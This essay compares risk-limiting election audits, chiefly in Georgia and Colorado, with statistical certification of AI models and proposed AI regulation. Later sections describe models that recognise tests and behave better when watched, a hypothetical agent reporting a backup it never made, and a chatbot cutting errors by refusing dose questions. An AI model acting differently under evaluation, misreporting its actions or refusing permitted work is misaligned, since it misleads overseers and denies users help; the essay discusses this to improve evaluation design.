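A compliance audit checks whether the ballots are fit to audit. Appel and Stark (2020) use the term in *Evidence-Based Elections* for checks on administrative procedures, ballot custody and physical security. Officials compare the number of voters with the number of ballots, account for every memory card, and inspect the seals and custody logs of the storage boxes. The aim is to ensure that nobody destroys, adds or modifies a ballot before the audit, a condition that Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2024) call ballot invariance in *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits*.

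Skipping this step can do more harm than wasting an audit, because a full hand count of unreliable paper records could turn a correct result into a wrong one. Other problems leave no paper to sample, as when a voter gives up on a long queue and never casts a ballot. *Best Practices*, a guide to post-election audits, lists accurate registration data and no unreasonable delays at the polls among the conditions for an outcome that reflects the voters' will.

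Georgia's hand count of the 2020 presidential race produced the same winner as the machine count. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) argues that the hand count was poor evidence of who won, because Georgia had no trustworthy inventory of ballots and nobody could tell whether the count was complete. In Fulton County, the published images show 1,927 batch sheets from the hand count, but the results spreadsheet has only 1,916 rows. Stark identified 11 sheets that were left out of the totals. They held over 3,900 votes, and the statewide lead was under 12,000. Stark found no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong.

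Adding those sheets would increase Biden's lead by 706 votes, so leaving them out did not help him win. But the error shows that a count of "every ballot" can miss some.

### The dispute over machine-marked ballots

Georgia requires in-person voters to use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints their choices on paper as words and as a QR code. The scanner uses only the QR code to count votes.

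A hacked or faulty device could print the right names with the wrong code. Voters cannot read the code, but a hand count of the printed names can expose the error. If the device prints the wrong name and a matching code, the name, the code and the count all agree, so no audit of the paper can detect the error. It can be caught only if the voter notices the wrong name.

Few voters check their printouts carefully. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not look at their printout, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. In an experiment with a device that changed one vote on every ballot, only 7% of voters noticed. If devices alter 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of voters catch the change, 4.65% of the votes are still wrong, which could shift the lead by 9.3 percentage points. About one voter in 285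 would complain, or three or four at a polling place with 1,000 voters. None of them could prove which name they had touched, so officials would have little basis for rerunning the election.

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, accept that people also make mistakes when they mark ballots by hand. But unlike a pen, a device can be hacked. Testing the devices doesn't resolve this problem, according to *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019).

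Georgia's officials reject this criticism. The state commissioned a study of more than 4,000 voters in 2020, in which 49% looked at their printout for at least a second but only 19% looked for more than five seconds. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that millions of voters checking their ballots proved that the counted votes were the intended ones, but these figures fall far short of proof. David Becker, whose organisation had the contract for the study, argued more convincingly that people who mark ballots by hand don't necessarily check them either, and sometimes fill in the wrong oval.

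In July 2026, the Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reported that an audit of 1,111,856 ballot images from the June runoff found 23 discrepancies, all on hand-marked ballots. But Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026) describes a comparison of images, batch results and machine records, which tests how well the machines read the ballots. The audit would have counted a ballot as accurate even if a device had clearly printed the wrong name on it.

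Officials can fairly say that nobody has shown Georgia's devices changed a vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution knew of no reports of misprinted ballots in 2020. Stark answers that Georgia has no procedure for recording such complaints, so the lack of reports means little.

A seven-year lawsuit over the devices did not resolve the question. In *Curling v. Raffensperger* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it could not consider the merits. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the dismissal a "resounding vindication" of the state's elections, but the judge wrote that the plaintiffs' work had identified "substantial concerns" about the system's administration and security.

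ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reports that a 2024 Georgia law would have ended the official use of QR codes in July 2026, but legislators have postponed the change until 2028. Counting the printed words would let voters read what the scanner counts, but it would not help voters who never look at the printout.

The audit's own role is less controversial. Verified Voting, which helped Georgia set up its audits, told the state in its *Letter to Georgia Secretary of State* that a risk-limiting audit is a tabulation audit, which checks whether machines counted the paper correctly. Officials are wrong to cite it as evidence of what voters chose.

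### What each safeguard prevents

Even with good paper, an insider could rig the audit itself. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) contains a safeguard against each of the obvious ways to do it:

| Safeguard | Cheat it blocks |
|---|---|
| Counties compile the ballot manifest independently of the voting system | Leaving a box off the list, so that the draw can never reach it |
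| Counties publish a hash of the manifest and the machine records before the draw | Correcting the records of the drawn ballots only, which makes a bad count look perfect |
| Members of the public roll dice to make the random seed | Choosing a seed whose sample misses the altered ballots |
| The state publishes the risk limit at least 32 days before the election | Relaxing the limit after a disappointing sample |
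| Audit board members from different parties check the seals and watch the retrieval of each ballot | Swapping or misreporting a ballot |

The dice matter because they keep anyone from choosing the seed. If a random sample has a 5% chance of missing a fraud, someone who can try seeds on a computer needs only about 20 attempts to find one whose sample misses it.

The order of the steps matters as much as the steps. Colorado's counties upload their hashed records on the tenth day after the election and roll the dice on the thirteenth. In Georgia's May 2026 audit, both happened on 28 May. Twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die, according to Georgia Recorder (2026), and the Georgia Secretary of State dates the post with the hash to 11:52 that morning. A good reason to let the public attend is that observers can check whether the hash came before the last roll.

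### Paying for an imperfect inventory

A proper manifest is slow to make because someone has to count the ballots in every batch by hand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, a 2026 paper by Fuller, Harrison and Russell, estimates that this accounts for 95% to 99% of audit time in large states with moderate margins. Officials can't rely on the machine's batch sizes instead, because errors in them about as large as the winner's lead can invalidate the audit.

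The three researchers treat the audit as a game against an adversary who sorts the ballots into batches after seeing the votes, chooses their identifiers and writes the machine's records. For example, the adversary can put the same identifier on every ballot with the same votes. If auditors draw a ballot and then look up its record, the two always match. But a single record now covers thousands of ballots, so the adversary can fill the remaining records with invented votes.

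To catch an adversary like this, officials weigh or measure each stack of ballots to estimate its size to within about 5%, and compare the estimate with the machine's figure. They then draw some batches at random and count them exactly. If 1% of the ballots were in batches whose reported size was wrong, 459 draws would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Auditors who draw ballots before looking up the records also check whether any two ballots in the sample share an identifier.

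Each of these checks can miss a problem, so each uses up part of the risk limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and officials assign 1% to the inventory. They also reserve half a point of a three-point lead for errors in batch sizes that the check might miss. The ballot comparison then has to meet a 4% limit with a 2.5-point lead, which takes about 260 ballots instead of 200. Examining the 60 extra ballots is well worth it if it spares officials from counting millions. For a comparison audit in California with a three-point lead, the researchers estimate that the total time falls by a factor of about 438.

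### Do the test cases resemble real use?

An AI certificate covers only the population that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a model fails 0.4% of short requests and 4% of long ones. If 5% of the test cases are long, its failure rate in the test is 0.58%, below a 1% limit. If 25% of real requests are long, its failure rate in use is 1.3%. A larger sample with the same share of long requests would not correct this error, but it would make the evaluator more confident in the result.

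An evaluator could reserve part of the margin for this mismatch, as Fuller and colleagues do for batch sizes. If at most 0.3% of real requests are of kinds the test leaves out, the failure rate in use can exceed the tested rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The evaluator would then test against a limit of 0.7% instead of 1%, which raises the minimum number of clean cases from 299 to 427.

Finding that 0.3% is much harder. Officials can weigh a box of ballots, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure how much of a chatbot's use a test leaves out. If the gap could be 2%, this argument cannot establish a 1% limit, whatever the test result. The condition holds well for a fixed log of past outputs, less well for a test that imitates such a log, and poorly for most benchmarks.

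### Fixing the model, the outputs and the draw

Public randomness works almost the same way in AI evaluation as in election audits. The developer publishes a hash of the model's files, and outsiders then roll dice to produce a seed that selects cases from a large private pool. By then, the developer can no longer tune the model to those cases. A public benchmark doesn't offer this protection because every developer knows all the questions in advance.

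The evaluator also has to keep the first output for each case, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of failing each time it answers a request. If the developer quietly reruns each failure once and keeps the second answer, the recorded failure rate drops to 0.04%.

If people check a sample of an automatic grader's verdicts, the developer has to publish a hash of all the verdicts before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, a developer who learns which 600 outputs people will check can correct those verdicts and leave the rest wrong.

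An audit of a log needs an independent inventory too. If a log of a million outputs contains 12,000 failures, its failure rate is 1.2%. Deleting 2,500 of the failures brings the rate below 1% but shrinks the log by only 0.25%. Evaluators could compare the size of the log with billing records or another count that the developer's model team doesn't control.

A hash of the model's files also helps show that the tested model is the deployed one, but it covers only part of the product. The model's tools, its safety filters and the developer's instructions all affect how often it fails, and developers change them frequently. Outsiders usually can't tell which version answered them. A cooperative developer can meet this condition for one release, but the certificate should lapse when any of these parts changes.

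### Who writes the record?

A certificate is only as reliable as its ground-truth labels, and blind review helps make those labels reliable. *Best Practices* recommends that people count ballots without knowing the expected result. Reviewers of a model's outputs should likewise judge them before seeing the automatic grade.

The dispute over ballot-marking devices has a parallel in AI evaluation. An AI agent that edits files or sends emails may finish by writing a summary of what it did. Reviewers who label this summary rely on a record that the tested system wrote, much as auditors in Georgia rely on paper that a device printed. The agent may write that it backed up the files when it had actually deleted them. Adding reviewers won't fix this, so the evaluator needs a record from outside the model, such as the computer's log of every file that changed.

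### Leaked cases and near-copies

If a model's training data included the test cases, its results may not predict how it handles new ones. Suppose half the pool of test cases leaked into the training data, and the model fails none of those but 1.8% of the rest. Its failure rate on the whole pool is 0.9%, so it can pass a 1% limit.

If the pool of test cases has leaked into the training data, selecting cases at random doesn't help, because every draw comes from that pool. Evaluators can write new cases after training ends and keep them private, although new cases may still resemble old ones. They can also use recent requests from real users. Developers usually don't disclose all their training data, so outsiders have to rely partly on developers' word that the test cases weren't in it.

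Near-copies cause the same error as running one prompt many times. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 templates and makes 300 cases from them by changing names and numbers. If the model always passes or always fails a given template, the 300 cases provide only 30 independent results. A result with no failures then supports an upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate, not 1%. The evaluator should treat the template as the unit of sampling, or draw cases from a source with far more variety.

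Duplicates are easier to handle when they occur naturally. If thousands of users ask the same question, it should count thousands of times in the failure rate, so the evaluator only has to draw the requests at random.

### When the model recognises the test

Selecting a ballot for an audit doesn't change the marks on it, but a model receives each test case as input and may respond differently if the case looks like a test.

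The mathematics does not protect against this, because it limits only the chance of passing a model whose failure rate *in the test* is at or above the threshold. Suppose a model fails 2% of requests in normal use, recognises three-quarters of the test cases, and never fails a case that it recognises. Its failure rate in the test is 0.5%. With a 1% threshold and bets on 0.5%, it would pass after about 1,900 cases on average, as would a model that really fails 0.5% of the time. Collecting more data would make it more certain to pass.

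Measurements in 2025 showed that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, doing much better than chance but not as well as people. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and by 2026 evaluators were reporting this more often. Counting such remarks gives only a rough idea of the problem, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

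Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In some experiments, models behaved better when they took the situation for a test, and suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition made bad behaviour more common. The effect varied between models and tasks, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. It is probably less of a concern for errors of knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a drug's correct dose can't supply it just because someone is checking. It matters most for failures the model could avoid, such as deceiving a user or taking a forbidden shortcut.

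Ballot-marking devices pose a partly similar problem, because malicious software could make them print votes correctly during a test and alter them during the election. Stark argues that no feasible amount of testing or election-day monitoring can show that these devices left the outcome unchanged. Election officials can avoid the problem by having voters mark ballots by pen, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent substitute for the model.

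The best available remedy is to sample from logs of real use. The model produced those outputs before anyone drew the sample, so its behavior couldn't depend on which ones an evaluator would check. Ballots are very similar, because voters cast them before auditors draw a sample. Logs also contain the requests people actually send, so the sample resembles real use for the period the logs cover.

But a model's logs exist only after its release. A developer can replay old requests to a new model, which makes the test realistic, but the new model may still detect oddities such as an old date or a tool that doesn't respond. Replay works poorly for long conversations because the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers. A developer could instead release the new model to a small random group of users and audit their logs before a wider release. Those users would bear the risk of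 any failures, so this approach is unsuitable when one failure could be catastrophic.

Logs can also be incomplete. Some users refuse to share their conversations, and developers may remove the most private ones, where failures could be unusually common. If 5% of all use is missing and the failure rate in the rest is 0.5%, the overall rate could still be over 5%. Reviewers may also miss failures that the text alone doesn't reveal, such as advice that a user later discovers was wrong. And a model might behave well in every log because it predicts that its developer is monitoring it, but behave differently where it predicts no monitoring.

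### Cases chosen to provoke failures

As in the audits that search for weak groups, cases picked because they look likely to fail can't measure an average failure rate. If a model fails on 0.5% of real requests, a skilled team might make it fail on 20 of 40 prompts, and a weak team on none. Neither result is good evidence of how often the model fails for the average user.

The weighting that corrects for uneven human checks doesn't work for attacks that testers invent, because it requires knowing each case's chance of selection. A tester can't say how likely they were to think of an attack, or how often real users would send something similar. Zhou and colleagues cite concerns that badly designed attempts to break a model are "security theater", the phrase Stark uses for Georgia's 2020 audit.

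Targeted tests are still essential because they can find dangerous failures that a random sample would almost never contain, and they show developers what to fix. *Best Practices* likewise suggests targeted samples as an option for small election contests.

A targeted test followed by random sampling can also show that a model exceeds an overall limit. Suppose testers find that a model often fails when users paste in long legal contracts. The evaluator then samples such requests at random from the logs and finds that they make up 3% of use and fail half the time. Those requests alone add 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate, so the model can't meet a 1% limit however well it handles everything else.

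Evaluators should leave the targeted cases out when they update the wealth for the overall failure rate. Counting their failures would unfairly penalise a developer who searched hard for problems, and counting their passes would let a developer earn a certificate with cases chosen because the model handles them well.

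## What would a rule requiring risk-limiting AI evaluation have to say?

A risk-limiting rule for AI would have to specify a population of cases, a kind of failure, a threshold, a risk limit and a consequence for models that don't pass. For a medical chatbot, it might ban sales until an independent evaluator has shown, at a 5% risk limit, that the chatbot gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1% of answers to patients' questions about doses. The EU's AI Act contains no such rule, and the main bills before the US Congress don't either, judging by published descriptions.

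### What the law requires instead

The AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Companies must test high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, before putting them on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. But the article gives no figures and doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. A company could choose a 1% failure threshold, test 100 cases, find no failures and declare success, although a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would also have no failures in 37% of such tests.

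Article 15 of the act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy here means how well a system does its job, and that the act sets no metric or threshold. Most companies may assess their own compliance, as long as they document which metrics they used, why those metrics suit the system, and how accurate it is overall and for particular groups. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on choosing and measuring accuracy metrics, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the hard choices, including acceptable error rates, to the companies.

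These duties were due to start in August 2026 but were delayed because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

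*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and independent organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could eventually write a maximum failure rate into the SAFE AI Act's standards, though most of that bill would take effect only after 18 months.

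No random sample could determine whether a developer's safeguards met the standard in the July 2026 version of FRONTIER, which its sponsor has since revised. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that risk in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

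According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California already requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing or modifying a frontier model. The law does not set a standard that those results must meet.

### A certificate modelled on aviation

*Bounding the Black Box*, the April 2026 proposal for certifying AI systems, borrows its approach from aviation. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the system must handle, such as glare on a camera. Two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is within the limit.

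RoMA tests one input at a time, such as a photo of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies of the photo and, for each copy, records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these confidence scores follow a normal curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often an altered copy would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of photos, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

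RoMA uses the curve to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the confidence in the wrong answer averages 20%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the network makes an error if that confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve the chance of an error is about one in a billion. Under a similar curve with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with ten degrees of freedom), the chance is 1 in 38,000, and a hundred altered copies would rarely be enough to tell the two curves apart. An RLA avoids this problem because its proof assumes only that the draws are random and the numbers are bounded.

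According to the paper, the normal curve often doesn't fit when a language model's input contains typos. In one such check, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size is over a million times the one-in-a-billion limit in the paper's main example.

gRoMA's margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions but is wasteful when failures are rare. With a 1% limit and a 5% risk of error, gRoMA would need about 15,000 photos even if RoMA found no chance of failure in any of them. The election method needs 299 clean cases. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's formula requires more than two quintillion photos. A computer that tested a million photos a second would take over 70,000 years. The paper's example is an automatic emergency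 braking system, but it reports no measured failure rate for one.

The certificate also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA alters only photos that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten in clear photos could get a perfect score if altering the photos never changed its correct answers. An RLA counts every sampled ballot, including those the machine misread.

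The proposal's best idea is to separate setting the limit from testing against it. A regulator who sets the limit in public has to defend it, and anyone who repeats the test can challenge the certificate. A sequential audit could replace RoMA and gRoMA as the test without changing how the limit is set.

### Choices that the rule has to make

A legislature can't set a sensible threshold for every AI product, so it would probably leave that to a regulator. The risk limit is better set in the statute, as in Georgia's election law, because one figure can serve for every product and officials then can't relax it for a favoured company.

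The rule would have to define failure more carefully than an election audit does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If one person in 500 has melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time. The rule would therefore need separate limits for missed melanomas and false alarms. To show that the app misses fewer than 5% of melanomas, an evaluator needs at least 59 people with melanoma. A random sample of the population would need about 29,500 people to include that many, so the evaluator should draw them from confirmed cases.

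Candidates in an election don't choose or pay the auditors. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the largest AI developers would each hire a government-licensed verifier. A verifier with a reputation for strictness might lose customers, and the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. The White House is also relying on developers to hire their own auditors and has given them until 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would be safer for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would assign an evaluator and pay it the same amount whatever the verdict.

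The evaluator should publish enough for outsiders to recalculate the wealth, including the threshold, the risk limit, the betting rule and the order of passes and failures. The test cases can stay private until the evaluator retires them. July's FRONTIER text would have let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets and security. Redaction is reasonable for the content of a dangerous prompt, but not for the number of failures.

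Since nobody can make a full count of future requests, the rule needs a default for models whose evaluation runs out of budget. Under MONITOR, a model without approval would stay off the market, so the developer would have to prove its case, much as an RLA presumes that the reported winner lost. Under the emergency powers in July's FRONTIER text, by contrast, a model could stay in use unless the commerce secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary would have to justify that finding at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A default less drastic than MONITOR's would let the developer sell the model with a higher certified failure rate on the label, such as 1.4% instead of 1%, for uses where the regulator considers that rate acceptable.

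### When a developer keeps trying

An election gets one audit, but a developer whose model doesn't pass can retrain it and try again. If every version should fail and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass grows quickly:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

*Bounding the Black Box* recommends that developers whose system doesn't pass retrain it on its weak spots and repeat certification, at the pace of ordinary software releases, but it doesn't correct for the repeated attempts. Even with a 1% error limit on each attempt, a developer who submitted a bad model every week for a year could have a 41% chance of at least one false pass.

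Applying the risk limit to a developer's whole series of attempts makes sense, because a developer can decide how often to try and stop at the first pass, whereas a candidate can't order another audit in the hope of better luck. The need for this correction isn't obvious, though. Georgia's 2026 audit applied a 5% limit to each of 20 contests without any adjustment, and twenty developers who each submit one bad model produce as many false passes on average as one developer who submits twenty.

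Such a limit works only if the regulator knows about every attempt. Otherwise, a developer could secretly hire five evaluators and publish the one favourable result. The rule should make developers register each attempt before the evaluator draws the first case, and void any certificate from an unregistered attempt. Competitors would learn something about release plans from the register, though publishing it after a delay would help. Developers don't need to register private rehearsals, since these can't raise the chance that a bad model passes an official test on new cases.

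The regulator can then split the risk limit among the attempts, which costs less than one might expect. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, with a 1% threshold, the average number of cases is:

| Rule | Risk limit for the attempt | Average cases |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 1,940 |
| Five attempts allowed, equal shares | 1% | 2,980 |
| Unlimited attempts, limit halves each time: first | 2.5% | 2,390 |
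| Fifth | 0.16% | 4,180 |
| Tenth | 0.005% | 6,420 |

Under the halving rule, each further attempt adds only about 450 cases. Still, a developer who fixed a real fault after nine failures would need about 2.7 times as many cases as a newcomer with an equally good model. Some developers would try to avoid the extra cases by renaming the product or moving it to a new subsidiary, so the register should track the model and its owners.

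Each attempt also needs fresh cases. Developers want to see which cases their model failed so they can fix the cause, but training on those cases spoils them as a test. The evaluator can reveal the failures and retire the cases, or keep the cases and reveal only the verdict. Revealing the failures is probably better for safety, but it takes more expert time. If an expert takes five minutes to label a case, an audit of 2,980 cases takes about 250 hours, and none of those labels can count towards the next attempt.

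### When should a certificate lapse?

A rule would have to specify when a changed system needs a new evaluation. Election law offers no guidance on this, because the ballots in a finished election don't change, while a chatbot can change every week. *Bounding the Black Box* would require a new certificate after any material update or change of use, and July's FRONTIER text would have required a new transparency report after a substantial modification. Neither settles what counts as "material" or "substantial", although FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write criteria.

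The rule would have to specify which changes to a model void its certificate. If every change did, a developer who updated a model weekly would need about 100,000 labelled cases a year, at 1,940 per audit. Letting developers decide which changes matter could allow many small updates to add up to a very different product without a new audit.

Some changes could be tested with less human labeling. Suppose a chatbot has a certificate for a failure rate below 0.7%, at a 2.5% risk limit, and the developer then changes only its safety filter. An evaluator can run the same outputs through both versions of the filter. The failure rate stays below 1% if the new filter causes new failures in fewer than 0.3% of cases. Showing that at another 2.5% risk limit takes at least 1,228 cases, but people have to label only the outputs on which the two filters differ. If the filters differ in 2% of cases, that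 is about 25 outputs. The two risk limits add up to 5%, so the combined guarantee of a failure rate below 1% has the usual 5% risk limit.

This shortcut doesn't work after retraining, so a retrained model should need a full audit.

A certificate needs an expiry date even if the model doesn't change, because people may start using the model differently. Between renewals, an evaluator could sample the model's logs and run a betting test that raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the failure rate has risen above the 1% limit. If the rate had doubled to 2%, the alarm would sound after about 770 cases on average. But the test starts from the assumption that the model is still good enough, so the absence of an alarm shouldn't be grounds for renewing the certificate.

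### Is a number worth having?

Under the AI Act, two companies with similar products can choose different metrics and thresholds, and both can call their accuracy appropriate. A rule with a fixed threshold and risk limit would make their results comparable, and people could debate and check specific numbers. A regulator that doubted a certificate could repeat the test.

A certified rate can also look more precise than it is. "Below 1%, at a 5% risk limit" accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't cover reviewers who overlook failures or test cases that don't resemble real use, and either error could easily be larger than the gap between 0.5% and 1%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that scientists don't agree on acceptable thresholds or error rates in different fields, so a single official figure could make a disputed value judgement look like a technical fact.

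A numerical limit also gives developers good reason to neglect whatever it leaves out and spend their safety budget on the failures that determine whether they can sell the product. The easiest way for a medical chatbot to give fewer wrong doses is to refuse to discuss doses. The regulator could add a limit on needless refusals, but not on harms that nobody has thought to measure, such as patients who stop consulting a doctor.

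No feasible random sample can rule out very rare catastrophes, and aviation doesn't rely on sampling to do so. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is a design target, and confidence that software meets it comes largely from strict control of how engineers write and check the code. A rule for AI would similarly need inspections, incident reports and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour alongside any failure-rate test.

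The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. It warned that if Congress overrode state laws before these existed, neither the federal government nor the states would have working rules. The December bills avoid this danger by leaving stronger state laws in place.

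A numerical rule therefore seems worth trying first for narrow products whose failures are fairly common and easy to label. Europe could take a smaller step without agreeing on a threshold. Its accuracy standard could require every company that reports a failure rate to state how many times it ran the test and the chance that the test would pass a system whose failure rate exceeds the company's own limit.
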